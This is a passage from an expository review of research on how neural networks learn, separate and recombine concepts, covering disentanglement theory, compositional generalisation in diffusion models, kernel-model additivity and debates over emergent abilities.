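Neither of the two main studies settles the matter alone. Liu and colleagues compared many tasks across different models but ran each model only once, while Baherwani and colleagues repeated runs but tested only a few tasks in small models. Van der Wal and colleagues provide more direct evidence with 50 extra Pythia runs. According to Liu and colleagues, those runs showed consistent phases of learning across random seeds and model sizes.

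Frequency is therefore the best-supported explanation for facts, and the random start explains much of the variation in timing. Dependence on simpler skills is plausible for composite tasks, but the order in which skills appear is weak evidence for it on its own. Abstraction is the least convincing as a separate cause, because models learned broad verb classes early and relative clauses late, and frequency and distance might explain both.

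### What probes miss

These tests treat learning as a single event. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) suggest that it is often more drawn out. They wanted to know when a model is learning a concept, because a probe can read the concept from the model's internal state long after the model has stopped learning about it.

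Their measure, Concept Energy, starts from a probe and takes the directions U in the internal state that the probe uses. At many tokens in real text, the researchers then calculate the gradient g, which describes how small changes in the internal state would change the loss. The share of the squared gradient that lies along the probe's directions is

π = Σ‖Uᵀg‖² / Σ‖g‖²

If the probe uses k out of d directions, k directions chosen at random would capture a share of k/d on average. Optimisation engagement, log₂[π/(k/d)], measures how far the actual share, π, exceeds this. With 15 directions out of 1,000, the random share is 1.5%, so an actual share of 6% gives a value of 2. Concept Energy is the probe's optimisation engagement minus that of a control probe, which learns arbitrary labels for the same words. The subtraction removes what a probe can achieve by memorising words.

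Wang and colleagues applied the measure to 12 concepts at 19 checkpoints of two Pythia models, with 410 million and 1 billion parameters. The concepts included parts of speech, grammatical relations, types of named entity, and statistics such as word frequency. The first clear peak in Concept Energy came before the probe's steepest improvement for 11 of the 12 concepts in the smaller model and nine in the larger one.

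This order depends on using the first peak. When Wang and colleagues used the highest peak instead, it came first for eight and seven concepts in the two models. The point at which half of the total positive energy had accumulated came first for only four concepts in each model. So the loss often becomes sensitive to a concept early, but most of that sensitivity doesn't reliably precede the probe.

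In both models, about 45% of the Concept Energy curves for individual layers had more than one peak. For word frequency, the energy in one layer peaked early, fell, and rose again to a high level, while the probe's score hardly moved. The probe alone would suggest that the model had finished learning the concept, but the loss was still sensitive to the directions that encode it. The model may be reinforcing the concept or using the same directions for something new. Concept Energy can't distinguish between these possibilities, and Wang and colleagues warn that it doesn't show whether the model uses a concept at all.

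They also compared internal measures with behaviour, including on subject-verb agreement. In the 410-million-parameter model, the probe improved fastest around step 297, Concept Energy first peaked around step 357, and the model's grammar improved fastest around step 1,414. This suggests that the model represents grammatical number well before it uses it. However, guessing the verb form from the word just before it is right 84.7% of the time, and the probe beat this figure only after about 1,000 steps. Some of the probe's early improvement may therefore have little to do with finding the subject.

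A second test compared both models' predictions with the frequencies of single tokens, pairs and triples in Wikipedia text. During training, a model's predictions first move towards such frequencies and then away from them. In all six comparisons, Concept Energy first peaked before the predictions were closest to the frequencies.

### Gaining and losing concepts later

Developers often continue to train a finished model on new text, which can make it lose concepts as well as gain them. To study this without interference from what a model already knew, Yao and colleagues gave invented names to 1,000 real concepts, half concrete (such as "dog") and half abstract (such as "love"), but kept the facts about each concept realistic. They trained four language models on these facts and then on unrelated biographies.

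Learning was measured as the rise in the model's score for the correct completion, and forgetting as the fall in that score during the second stage. Concepts varied widely in both, even though the training was the same for all of them. The more strongly a model learned a concept, the more it tended to forget that concept afterwards.

Part of that link may come from how Yao and colleagues calculated it. If s₀, s₁ and s₂ are a concept's scores before training, after the first stage and after the second, learning is s₁ − s₀ and forgetting is s₁ − s₂. If s₁ is high by chance, it raises both values. Using a separate measurement of s₁ for each would make the finding more reliable.

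The researchers also searched for each concept's circuit, a small set of connections that preserves at least 70% of the network's performance on that concept. As a model learned, the circuits became denser and then stabilised. In the second stage they briefly became denser still before thinning out, so forgetting didn't begin with a simple loss of connections. In GPT-2 Large, circuit density correlated with both how much the model had learned a concept (a rank correlation of 0.45) and how much it had forgotten it (0.46), though the same caution about s₁ applies.

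Concepts also affected one another. Yao and colleagues trained language models on each concept together with 100 others that were very, moderately or hardly similar to it. The table gives the average probability of the correct completion.

| Model | Very similar | Moderately similar | Hardly similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.575 | 0.672 | 0.759 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 0.754 | 0.811 | 0.877 |
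| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.781 | 0.846 | 0.889 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.807 | 0.828 | 0.881 |

All four models did worst when the other concepts were very similar. Similar verbs, by contrast, seemed to help each other in GPT-2 small. The difference may be that "give" and "sell" accept many of the same nouns, so what the model learns about one usually applies to the other. Two invented animals may share most of their properties and still require different answers, and the model then has only their unfamiliar names to tell them apart.

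## Concepts that the training data does not separate

A model can train on many examples of a concept, with a strong signal, and still not learn it as a separate concept. If every triangle in the training data is red and every circle is blue, a network that represents colour and shape as one property fits the data just as well as one that represents them separately. Longer training doesn't help, because neither network makes errors that training could correct.

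Mixing the colours and shapes evenly removes this problem, but a learner trained only on pictures still cannot determine which concepts a person would name.

### Two sets of concepts behind the same pictures

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved this for unsupervised learning, where a network gets examples without labels. Many researchers had hoped that such networks would find factored representations, which are internal codes in which each concept has its own part. (The usual word for them is "disentangled".)

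The proof relies on a rotation. Suppose each picture shows one circle whose size z₁ and brightness z₂ vary independently, each following the same bell curve around zero. Now describe the circles with two other numbers:

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2

A big bright circle has a high u₁, and a small bright one has a high u₂. On a graph of size against brightness, the circles form a round cloud, and u₁ and u₂ are the axes turned by 45 degrees. A round cloud looks the same from every angle, so u₁ and u₂ are independent and follow the same bell curve, just as size and brightness do. Together they contain everything needed to draw the circle.

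The training pictures would therefore be exactly the same if u₁ and u₂ were the basic concepts and size and brightness were derived from them. Raising u₁ by 1 while u₂ stays fixed makes the circle bigger and brighter, by about 0.71 on each scale, so a code with one part for each u value mixes size with brightness. The pictures contain no evidence against such a code.

The full theorem covers any two or more independent continuous variables. Locatello and colleagues convert each variable to its percentile and then to the matching value on a bell curve, rotate these values together, and reverse the two conversions. The new variables have the same distribution as the old ones, but each new variable depends on all the old ones. Infinitely many rotations have this effect. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) stresses that even infinite data would not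 show which variables are the right ones. The proof assumes that the concepts are independent, but Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for correlated ones (*A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, 2020).

The theorem does not cover concepts with only two values, but a similar construction works for them. In a dataset with equal numbers of red circles, blue circles, red triangles and blue triangles, a concept called "mismatch" can replace shape. Mismatch is 0 for red circles and blue triangles and 1 for the other two classes. Colour and mismatch are independent, and together they determine the class just as colour and shape do.

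A model that only has to produce convincing pictures can do so equally well with either set of concepts. Which set it learned matters when someone wants to change one concept without changing the others.

Locatello and colleagues also tested whether existing methods find the right concepts anyway. They trained more than 12,000 variational autoencoders, networks that compress a picture into a few numbers and then rebuild it. They used six methods designed to encourage factored codes, each at six strengths, on seven image datasets with known concepts, and repeated every combination with 50 random seeds. The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in how well the codes separated the concepts. Method and strength together explained 59%, and the rest was due to the random seed.

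Locatello and colleagues found no reliable way to pick out the good runs without labels. With the same measure of separation, settings that had worked on one dataset did at least as well on another as a randomly chosen model in only 59.3% of trials. They leave open the possibility that the task can be done in practice, because real data may have structure that a suitable method could exploit. But they argue that something other than the pictures has to favour the right concepts.

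### What breaks the tie

Labels are the most direct solution. If the training data gives the size and brightness of every circle, a network can learn how each affects the picture. Pairs of pictures can also help. Two pictures of the same circle before and after a change of brightness differ in one z value but in both u values, so a learner designed to find values that change one at a time would learn size and brightness rather than the u values. Locatello and colleagues suggest using grouped examples, the order of events, and settings where the learner can interact with objects.

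The coloured-shapes testbed uses exact labels, so the impossibility result doesn't apply to it directly. But even exact labels don't guarantee that a network can recombine concepts. Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, using pictures of two simple shapes, called sprites, on a black background. The networks received each sprite's position, shape, size and colour and had to draw the picture.

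One network drew the whole picture at once, while the other had two parts that each drew one sprite and a fixed rule for laying one drawing over the other. In the restricted training set, one sprite always had a base configuration while the other varied freely. The front sprite had two base configurations so that it didn't always hide the same part of the back one. The scores below are R² values, where a perfect network scores 1 and one that always outputs the average picture scores 0.

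| Training set | Network | Familiar combinations | All combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random combinations | Single | 0.931 | 0.931 |
| Random combinations | Two-part | 0.957 | 0.957 |
| Restricted | Single | 0.948 | −0.500 |
| Restricted | Two-part | 0.957 | 0.951 |
| Restricted, some positions missing | Two-part | 0.954 | 0.895 |

The single network could draw every kind of picture when it was trained on random combinations, so it was large enough for the task. When it was trained on the restricted set, it fitted the training pictures almost perfectly, but on the full range it did worse than if it had always drawn the average picture. It could fit the restricted set without treating the two sprites separately.

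Wiedemer and colleagues also proved when a network is certain to succeed. They write the picture as

f(z) = C(φ₁(z₁), …, φ_K(z_K))

where φ_k draws the k-th component from its own values z_k, and C combines the drawings. A model that fits the training data perfectly will also get every new combination right if it meets three main conditions. It must use the same C as the process that made the data. Every value of every component must appear somewhere in training. The combinations must also vary enough to reveal each component completely, which fails if the front sprite always hides the same part of the back one. Formally, for each value of a component, one adds up the derivatives of C with respect to φ_k over training examples containing that value, and the resulting matrix must have full rank.

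The simplest case is one where C just adds the drawings together. For a new combination of a and b, with a₀ and b₀ as the base configurations,

f(a, b) = f(a, b₀) + f(a₀, b) − f(a₀, b₀)

so three familiar pictures determine the fourth. This doesn't work for the colour and size of a single circle. Adding a large blue circle to a small red one and subtracting a large red one gives a small blue circle surrounded by a ring of background plus blue minus red. A different C is needed, such as one that multiplies an outline by a colour.

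The experiments mostly support these conditions. When some horizontal positions were missing for one sprite, the errors appeared exactly at those positions. When the two sprites were always in nearly the same place, the average score on all combinations fell to 0.589, and scores varied widely between runs. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. A version with transparent sprites can't satisfy the third condition but still scored 0.979. Park and colleagues' diffusion models also learned to draw small blue circles without any built-in rule for combining colour and size.

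The guarantee is also hard to apply to realistic data. The proof needs a perfect fit and a known C, which Wiedemer and colleagues consider roughly realistic for objects in a scene but not for language. *Compositional World Knowledge leads to High Utility Synthetic data* (2025) relates its approach to this theorem but acknowledges that it can offer no guarantee, because the rank condition is difficult to establish for its data.

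### Labels that leave out the colour

Captions often omit what the writer takes for granted. When a training description leaves out a concept present in the example, this is called *underspecification*. Park and colleagues studied it by training diffusion models on red circles, blue circles and red triangles, and then requesting blue triangles. They masked the entry for "red" in a certain percentage of the labels for red triangles. They left the images unchanged, and the test label always stated both the colour and the shape.

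Without masking, the model drew blue triangles correctly. As the percentage of masked labels rose, the requested blue triangles turned purple and then red, and with full masking the model drew only red ones. Masking also slowed learning. When half the labels lacked "red", three of five runs still failed after 2,000 training steps, although a stronger colour input could produce blue triangles much earlier.

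A likely reason is that the network has to link the redness to something in the label. If the label is "red triangle", the network can link it to "red", which also makes circles red. If the label is only "triangle", the network has to link it to "triangle". A request for a blue triangle then contains one word that makes the shape blue and another that makes it red.

Even when every red triangle lacks its colour label, the training data still fits the correct rule, in which the label sets the colour of both shapes, because the circles show what "red" and "blue" mean. But no training picture shows a triangle labelled "blue", so the data also fits a rule in which triangles are red regardless of the label.

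Park and colleagues describe the effect with a variant of their rolling-ball formula. Let z₁ be colour, from 0 for red to 1 for blue, and z₂ shape, from 0 for circle to 1 for triangle. The height of the surface is

L = ((1 − sα) − z₁)² + (1 − z₂)²

where α is the percentage of masked labels and s, which they set to 0.01, is the effect of each percentage point. The ball rolls downhill as before, so if it starts at z₁ = 0, its colour at time t is

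z₁(t) = (1 − sα)(1 − e^(−2t))

Masking therefore shifts the target for colour. The ball ends at 1 (blue) without masking, at 0.5 (purple) with 50% masking and at 0 (red) with full masking. The formula can also account for the slowdown. If an image counts as blue once z₁ passes 0.5, it turns blue at t ≈ 0.35 without masking, at 0.55 with 25% masking, at 0.90 with 40%, and never with 50% or more.

The formula summarises the results but doesn't explain them, because Park and colleagues assumed that the target shifts in proportion to α and chose an s that makes fully masked triangles red. The formula also implies that longer training can't remove the bias. The runs with 50% masking can't test this properly, because they are at the borderline, where some succeeded and others failed.

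### Why the strawberry stays red

People seldom write "red strawberry", because readers already know what colour strawberries are. A caption such as "a bowl of strawberries" is therefore like a label with the colour masked, and a model trained on many such captions may learn redness as part of the meaning of "strawberry". In a prompt for a yellow strawberry, the word "strawberry" then conflicts with "yellow". Park and colleagues use this to explain why PixArt-α generated a red strawberry when prompted for a yellow one.

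Okawa and colleagues give a similar example from Stable Diffusion 2.1. The model could draw lizards and goldfish in unusual colours, but when they asked for coloured pandas, it changed the background or the lighting instead. They suspect that its training data did not include pandas in different colours.

That suspicion is about missing pictures, but the masking experiment tested the effect of missing words. Web data probably has both problems, since yellow strawberries are rare and captions rarely mention that the others are red. Park and colleagues kept the pictures constant, so their experiment shows that captions alone can cause the error in a small model. It doesn't show how much captions contribute to the error in PixArt-α, and they report no count of its training captions. The distinction matters in practice because better captions could supply the missing words without new pictures.

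### A training set that fuses small size with triangles

Okawa and colleagues also built an adversarial training set of large red circles, large red triangles, large blue circles and small blue triangles. (The paper's text lists the blue circles as small, but the result makes sense only if they are large.) The set includes every value of shape, size and colour, but its only small objects are triangles.

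After training on this set, the model drew small triangles when given the labels for small red circles and small blue circles. It had evidently learned "small" to mean "small triangle", which fits all four training classes.

The correct rule also fits the four training classes, and it is simpler in the sense that it is additive. Suppose shape, size and colour each have a label entry of 0 or 1, and the predicted shape is a constant plus a fixed contribution from each entry. The four training classes give four equations for the constant and the three contributions, and in the only solution shape depends on the shape entry alone. A purely additive model would therefore get the small circles right. The diffusion model isn't limited to adding contributions, so it could also learn that small objects are always triangles.

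Okawa and colleagues then tried to repair the model by fine-tuning it (training it further on new data), adding one of the missing classes at a time. After they added large blue triangles, the model still drew small triangles in place of small circles. This isn't very surprising, since large triangles don't contradict the rule that small objects are triangles.

Small circles do contradict it, but fine-tuning the model on them overwrote what it had learned before, including the shape and colour of large blue triangles. Okawa and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning is generally insufficient for teaching new capabilities, but their evidence comes from a small model and a few added classes. They also used as high a learning rate for fine-tuning as for the original training, which may have contributed to the overwriting.

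### When separate inputs are not enough

A model can represent concepts separately and still combine them incorrectly. Lippl and Stachenfeld (2025), in *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, analysed this with *kernel models*, which have a fixed internal representation and train only the final weights that turn it into an output. Very wide neural networks, and networks with large initial weights, behave approximately like kernel models.

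Lippl and Stachenfeld assume that the similarity between two inputs depends only on how many components they share. A red circle is then as similar to a blue circle as it is to a red square. They consider this the best case for recombination, and prove that the model's output is always a sum of values, one for each component and one for each combination of components that it saw in training. They call this *conjunction-wise additivity*. With two components, the output for a training example is

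f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂) + f₁₂(z₁, z₂)

and for a new pair it is only f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂). The term f₁₂ allows the model to fit any training data, exceptions included, but it contributes nothing to a new pair.

The model therefore can't solve some tasks. Suppose it has to give a high output if two items belong to the same group and a low output otherwise. A and B belong to one group, and D and E to another. If all the pairs are new, the outputs for the two matching pairs, (A, B) and (D, E), add up to f₁(A) + f₂(B) + f₁(D) + f₂(E). The outputs for the mismatched pairs, (A, E) and (D, B), have the same total, so the matching pairs can't both be high while the mismatched pairs are both low. Nor can the model infer that A and C belong together if it learns that A goes with B and B with C. But it can infer a ranking, because each item can contribute a value for its rank.

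Even when an additive solution exists, the model may miss it because of what Lippl and Stachenfeld call a *memorisation leak*. In one of their tasks, each of two symbols stands for a number from −4 to 4, and the model must output their sum. Training includes only pairs with at least one 0. How the model divides the answer between the individual symbols and the pair depends on their *salience*, which is how strongly the representation encodes each of them. Suppose the salience is 0.4 for each symbol and 0.2 for the pair, for a total of 1.

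For the training pair (1, 0), the output must be 1. Gradient descent finds the solution with the smallest weights, which divides this output in proportion to salience. It therefore assigns 0.4/(0.4 + 0.2) = 2/3 to the symbol for 1 and the remaining 1/3 to the pair. For (2, 0), it assigns 4/3 to the symbol for 2 and 2/3 to the pair. For the new pair (1, 2), only the symbols contribute, so the model outputs 2/3 + 4/3 = 2 instead of 3, even though it fits the training data perfectly.

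In general, the model multiplies the correct sum of a new pair by

m = pS/(1 + (p − 2)S)

where S is the salience of a single symbol and p is the number of values that the model has seen in every possible pairing. In the example, S = 0.4 and p = 1, so m = 2/3. With p = 4, m rises to 8/9. The distortion disappears only if the pair has no salience, which makes S equal to 0.5. Adding more layers can make things worse. In networks with random weights and a common type of nonlinear unit, the salience of the full combination approaches 1 as the number of layers grows, and the model turns into a look-up table of its training data.

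The other failure is *shortcut bias*, in which a model relies on a clue that happens to work for most of the training data. Lippl and Stachenfeld give an example with two features, each of which points to category 1 or category 2, and a context that determines which feature counts. They withhold every case where the first feature points to category 2 and the second to category 1. Two thirds of the remaining cases in context 1 then belong to category 1, and two thirds of those in context 2 belong to category 2, so context alone predicts the category two thirds of the time.

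A model can therefore predict the category from the context alone and memorise the exceptions. This fits the training data but gives the wrong answer for every withheld case. In the withheld cases from context 1, the first feature indicates category 2 but the model predicts category 1. In those from context 2, the correct category is 1 but the model predicts 2. Depending on the saliences, kernel models got either all the withheld cases right or none. When Lippl and Stachenfeld withheld fewer combinations, the context predicted only 9/16 of the training data and many more models succeeded.

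The word "strawberry" may work like the context in this task, since it predicts the colour red in most training pictures. But the kernel models in the theory output a number or a category, so the comparison with image generators is only an analogy.

### The same failures in deep networks

Lippl and Stachenfeld tested the theory on three kinds of deep network, using pictures that each combined several handwritten digits or small photographs. They trained all of the networks' weights. The networks could in principle have learned non-additive rules, but an additive formula still predicted their answers to new combinations well.

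The networks' sums for new pairs were also too small by a roughly constant factor. They were closer to the true sums when the networks were trained on more values in every pairing, and when the two digits were further apart in the picture. Distance matters because a convolutional network processes small patches first, so it encodes neighbouring digits more strongly as a pair. The theory also correctly predicted that it would make little difference whether the withheld values lay inside or outside the training range, with one exception for the largest training set. In the context task, the networks did worse than chance when all the critical combinations were missing and better than chance when only some were.

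These results support the theory's qualitative predictions. Lippl and Stachenfeld provide no quantitative bounds for deep networks and didn't test large language models. They also examined 1,800 autoencoders of the kinds Locatello and colleagues had studied. On average, models built on these autoencoders' codes were again roughly additive, and none could reliably infer which items belonged together. But contrary to the theory's prediction, errors were no lower when single components were more salient. The codes only partly met the theory's assumption about similarity, so real representations may need a more detailed account.

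### Large models and the impossibility result

Park and colleagues argue that modern generative models do separate some concepts, "despite impossibility results from prior work". They point to studies that found image generators internally represent depth and the distinction between objects and background. These findings, together with models' ability to recombine concepts learned from captions, are good evidence that large models can separate at least some concepts.

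This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns arbitrary data without labels. Captions provide labels, and real data and network designs may favour some solutions over others, as *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* also acknowledges. The success of large models shows that such help is often enough, but not which kind was responsible or whether a model will separate concepts that are strongly correlated in its data.

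Language models are a harder case because nobody labels the concepts in most of their training text. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, offer a theoretical explanation for why these models might still represent concepts. They assume that hidden concepts with discrete values, such as topic, generate both the text so far, x, and the next token. If a model predicts the next token perfectly, its final internal state is approximately

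f(x) ≈ A[log p(c = cᵢ | x)]ᵢ + b

The square brackets list the log probability, given the text, of each possible combination of concept values cᵢ. The matrix A mixes these entries, and b is constant. The approximation requires, among other things, that the text and next token almost completely determine the concepts, and that the model's codes for different tokens are varied enough. Liu and colleagues report results consistent with the theory for Pythia, Llama and DeepSeek models.

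The theorem helps explain why a simple probe can often read a concept from a language model, but the mixing matrix A leaves the original ambiguity in place. Colour and shape describe the same four classes as colour and mismatch. Switching from one pair to the other only reorders the four log-probabilities, and a different A can compensate for that, so the formula holds equally well for both pairs. To find the direction for a particular concept, researchers typically choose the concept themselves and then compare texts that differ only in that concept.

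## How training on some combinations yields others

A model can learn to draw combinations of concepts that its training data lacks when the training labels name every concept and the data keeps the concepts separate. How soon the model learns a new combination depends on how far it is from the training classes, and the model's reliability in drawing it depends on how many other combinations the training data contains.

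### Nearby combinations come first

In the experiment by Okawa and colleagues with shape, colour and size, three of the withheld classes were at distance 1 from the training data, and small blue triangles were at distance 2. By the fourth epoch (an epoch is one pass through the training data), the generated objects had roughly the requested shape and size, but most were still red up to the tenth epoch. The model began to draw blue objects in the distance-1 classes at about the 20th epoch, and small blue triangles at about the 40th. When the researchers added background colour as a fourth concept, the model again learned combinations in order of distance, from 1 to 3.

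Colour delayed the last class, and it isn't clear why. Most objects in the training data were red, but circles and large objects were just as common. Concept signal doesn't obviously explain the delay either, because changing the colour alters every pixel of an object. It alters fewer pixels on a small triangle, which may have mattered, but Okawa and colleagues didn't measure the signals.

### Why success looks sudden

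The score in this experiment multiplies the accuracies for shape, colour and size, so it is high only if all three are high. Suppose a model's accuracy is 0.95 for shape, 0.95 for size and 0.10 for colour. The product is 0.09, although the average is 0.67. If colour accuracy then rises to 0.90, the average increases to 0.93 and the product to 0.81. For small blue triangles, Okawa and colleagues found that an additive score suggested smooth progress, while the product stayed low for a long time and then rose sharply. They propose that the same arithmetic partly explains why large neural networks seem to acquire some abilities abruptly as they grow.

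They also offer a simple formula, which treats learning as a series of coin tosses. At each training step, the model has a probability p of learning each concept, independently of the others, and it never forgets one. After t steps, the probability that it still lacks a given concept is (1 − p)^t. The probability that it has learned all n concepts is therefore

P = (1 − (1 − p)^t)^n

and P reaches a chosen level P* at step

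t* = ⌈log(1 − P*^(1/n)) / log(1 − p)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With p = 0.01 and one concept, P reaches 80% when 0.99^t falls to 0.2, which happens at step 161. With three concepts, the model must have each one with a probability of 0.8^(1/3), or about 93%, and that takes until step 263.

| Concepts | P at step 50 | P at step 100 | P at step 200 | Step at which P reaches 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
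| 1 | 39% | 63% | 87% | 161 |
| 3 | 6% | 25% | 65% | 263 |
| 10 | under 0.1% | 1% | 24% | 380 |

The training time required grows only with the logarithm of the number of concepts. Each doubling adds 60 to 70 steps in this example, so a model should learn increasingly complicated combinations with little extra training.

The formula explains a late start better than a steep climb. The curve for one concept rises by a full percentage point in its first step, while the curve for three concepts never rises by more than about half a point per step. The rise in the three-concept curve looks sudden because the curve is almost flat at first.

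The assumptions also fit the experiment poorly. The model learned shape and size early and colour late, and once shape and size are right, the product depends only on colour accuracy. The abrupt rise at the end was therefore mostly a rise in colour accuracy, which multiplication doesn't explain. The assumption that models never forget is also doubtful, since Yang and colleagues found that accuracy on an unseen combination can fall for a while during training.

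### Whether the jump is only in the score

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) raises a general objection to reports of sudden abilities. These reports typically compare language models of different sizes and find that small models fail a task completely while larger ones succeed. The paper argues that the jump comes from the researcher's choice of score. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. A model that gets each token right 50% of the time, independently, scores 0.1%. At 80% per token it scores 11%, and at 95% it scores 60%. Steady improvement per token therefore produces a score that stays near zero and then rises sharply.

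A pass mark has an even stronger effect. In an example from *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a model's quality is z = a log s + b, where s is its size. If a benchmark reports only whether z exceeds a threshold, the result jumps from 0 to 1 at one size, although quality grows smoothly. When Schaeffer and colleagues replotted published results with continuous scores, they found mostly smooth curves, according to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025). They accepted that some jumps might be real.

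The objection and the multiplicative explanation use the same arithmetic. Okawa and colleagues call the smooth additive curve deceptive, while Schaeffer and colleagues would say that of the abrupt one. The product is the more useful score for someone who wants a small blue triangle, because a small red one won't do. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) similarly argues that a score should be chosen for what it shows about mastery of the task. But a jump in the product is not evidence that anything inside the network changed suddenly.

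Finding real jumps requires scores that have no threshold. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) uses two such scores on the multiple-choice exams MMLU and C-Eval. One is the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer, and the other is the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options. Like accuracy, both scores improved only after the model's pretraining loss had dropped below a certain level. This is good evidence of a turning point, although the improvement after it could still be gradual.

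*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compares training runs that differ in their random seeds. Small models that learned addition fell into separate groups when adding numbers of unfamiliar length. To check whether strict scoring had created these groups, the researchers scored each model by the loss on its worst token, which has no cut-off, and the groups remained. *Evidence of Phase Transitions* reports that several continuous measures of a small language model's behaviour, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly at the same time.

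*From Approximation to Emergence* treats a claim of sudden learning as stronger if the jump still appears when the score, test examples and prompt are changed, and if researchers find a mechanism for it. The copying skill that Baherwani and colleagues studied does well by this standard, because the probability of the correct token jumped at the same time as the attention patterns that produced it. Nobody has shown the same for small blue triangles. The objection therefore probably applies to many reported jumps but not all, and it may or may not apply to the late rise in colour.

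### How many pairings a value needs

Sethi and colleagues found that the number of different combinations in the training data matters more for recombination than the number of images. Their set of controlled experiments, the Visual Generative Lab, used four shapes and eight colours, which make 32 combinations. They kept the total number of images fixed and varied the *coverage*, the share of all possible combinations that appears in training, by using 8, 16 or 24 of the 32. Higher coverage therefore meant lower *density*, the number of images per combination, which ranged from 208 to 1,875.

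Accuracy on the withheld combinations rose as the training set covered more colour-shape combinations, even though this left fewer images of each. Tripling the number of images without adding combinations brought no consistent gain. A new pairing gives the network evidence about how colour and shape vary independently, while another image of a familiar pairing adds little new information.

Sethi and colleagues then varied the number of shapes and colours, using about 15,000 images each time. An image counted as correct only if both its shape and its colour were right. The table's shapes-per-colour figures follow from the other columns.

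| Shapes and colours | Combinations in training | Colours per shape | Shapes per colour | Withheld combinations correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 8 | 8 of 32 | 2 | 1 | 38.4% |
| 8 and 8 | 16 of 64 | 2 | 2 | 42.0% |
| 4 and 16 | 16 of 64 | 4 | 1 | 59.1% |
| 4 and 8 | 16 of 32 | 4 | 2 | 89.6% |
| 8 and 16 | 32 of 128 | 4 | 2 | 100% |
| 8 and 8 | 32 of 64 | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| Six larger training sets | 24 to 96 | 6 to 12 | 2 to 6 | 100% |

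Accuracy was near 40% when each shape appeared in two colours on average, between 59% and 100% with four colours, and 100% with six or more. The variation at four colours seems to depend on how many shapes each colour appeared on. The lowest accuracy at four colours came from the training set in which each colour appeared on only one shape, so that purple, for instance, might always be a square. Colour then predicts shape perfectly, so a model has little in the data from which to learn the two separately.

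The share of combinations used in training predicts success less reliably. Training on a quarter of them gave 38% with four shapes and eight colours and 100% with eight shapes and 16 colours, though the second figure comes from a single run. With only 12 settings, Sethi and colleagues couldn't determine whether the number of colours per shape predicts success better than the total number of training combinations.

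Chance also affected the results. Three training runs on the same 16 of the 32 combinations gave results from 68.8% to 100%. Four of five different random selections gave 100% and the other gave 87.5%, so the choice of combinations mattered less than their number.

### Pairs that are harder to recombine

Sethi and colleagues ran similar tests on other pairs of concepts. The table gives the lower of the two concepts' accuracies on combinations absent from training.

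| Pair | 25% coverage | 50% coverage | 75% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and position | 97.4 | 100 | 100 |
| Colour and shape | 93.2 | 95.6 | 100 |
| Position and size | 46.3 | 96.0 | 99.7 |
| Position and rotation | 5.6 | 73.8 | 100 |
| Position and shape | 12.9 | 54.6 | 100 |
| Colour and count | 38.2 | 37.7 | 97.4 |
| Size and shape | 26.2 | 50.5 | 72.3 |
| Shape and count | 13.3 | 13.7 | 10.0 |

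Colour and shape scored higher here at 25% coverage than in the earlier test, partly because these models trained on 11 combinations instead of eight and partly because the table scores each concept separately. In this series every combination had the same number of images, so models with higher coverage also had more images and more training steps. Unlike the fixed-budget experiment, the table therefore can't isolate the effect of coverage.

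Six pairings are not enough for some pairs of concepts. When training covered 50% of the combinations of position and shape, each shape appeared in about ten positions, yet barely half of the images generated for the withheld combinations had the right shape.

Size and shape may be difficult to combine because a square and a triangle with the same size label cover different numbers of pixels, so the network can't apply one rule to both. At 75% coverage, most errors were objects of the right shape but the wrong size. Two thirds of these size errors were triangles of one size, which the model drew about 8% too large.

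Shape and count is the only pair in which neither concept improved with coverage. At 75% coverage, 10.0% of the images had the right shapes and 46.4% had the right number of objects. The objects stood close together in a row, and in 79% of the images some of them merged into one blob that matched no shape. The test also had only 12 combinations, from four shapes and counts of one to three, so at 75% coverage each shape appeared with two or three counts. Models also did badly on colour and shape with so few pairings. The result may therefore be due more to this set-up than to counting.

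Adding concepts doesn't necessarily make recombination harder when the training data covers most combinations. Sethi and colleagues trained one model on 75% of the combinations of size, position, shape and colour. It got all four concepts right on every withheld combination of familiar values.

### Larger networks and many more combinations

Realistic data cannot cover 75% of combinations, because the number of combinations multiplies with every added concept. In *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) tested whether ordinary networks can generalise from a much smaller share. They used artificial tasks instead of pictures so that they could fully control the combinations.

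Their main set of tasks, the *hyperteacher*, has M modules, each of which is a table of weights Θ. A task selects up to K modules, adds them together with strengths z between 0.5 and 1, and uses the sum as the weights of a small network:

y = Ω ReLU(Σ z_k Θ_k x)

Here x is a list of 16 input numbers, Ω is a set of weights that all tasks share, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A module corresponds to a concept value, and a task to a concept class. A second network, the student, receives x and a description of the task, and has to output y. The student was a multilayer perceptron, a plain network with no built-in parts for separate modules.

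Redhardt and colleagues withheld between 12.5% and 99.9% of the tasks. Student networks did better on withheld tasks when the family of tasks was larger, even if the withheld share stayed the same. The number of training tasks a student needed for an R² above 0.95 grew much more slowly than the total number of tasks. Given enough training tasks, larger students also did better, even though a larger network can memorise more tasks. Transformers needed fewer training tasks than multilayer perceptrons.

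The form of the description mattered little. Students that received module strengths directly or in a sentence reached an R² of 1.00 on withheld tasks, and those that had to infer the task from examples reached 0.97. The researchers reproduced the main findings with a different set of tasks, in which a network chooses moves on a grid to satisfy several preferences at once. Accuracy on withheld tasks was between 82% and 92%, depending on the form of the description.

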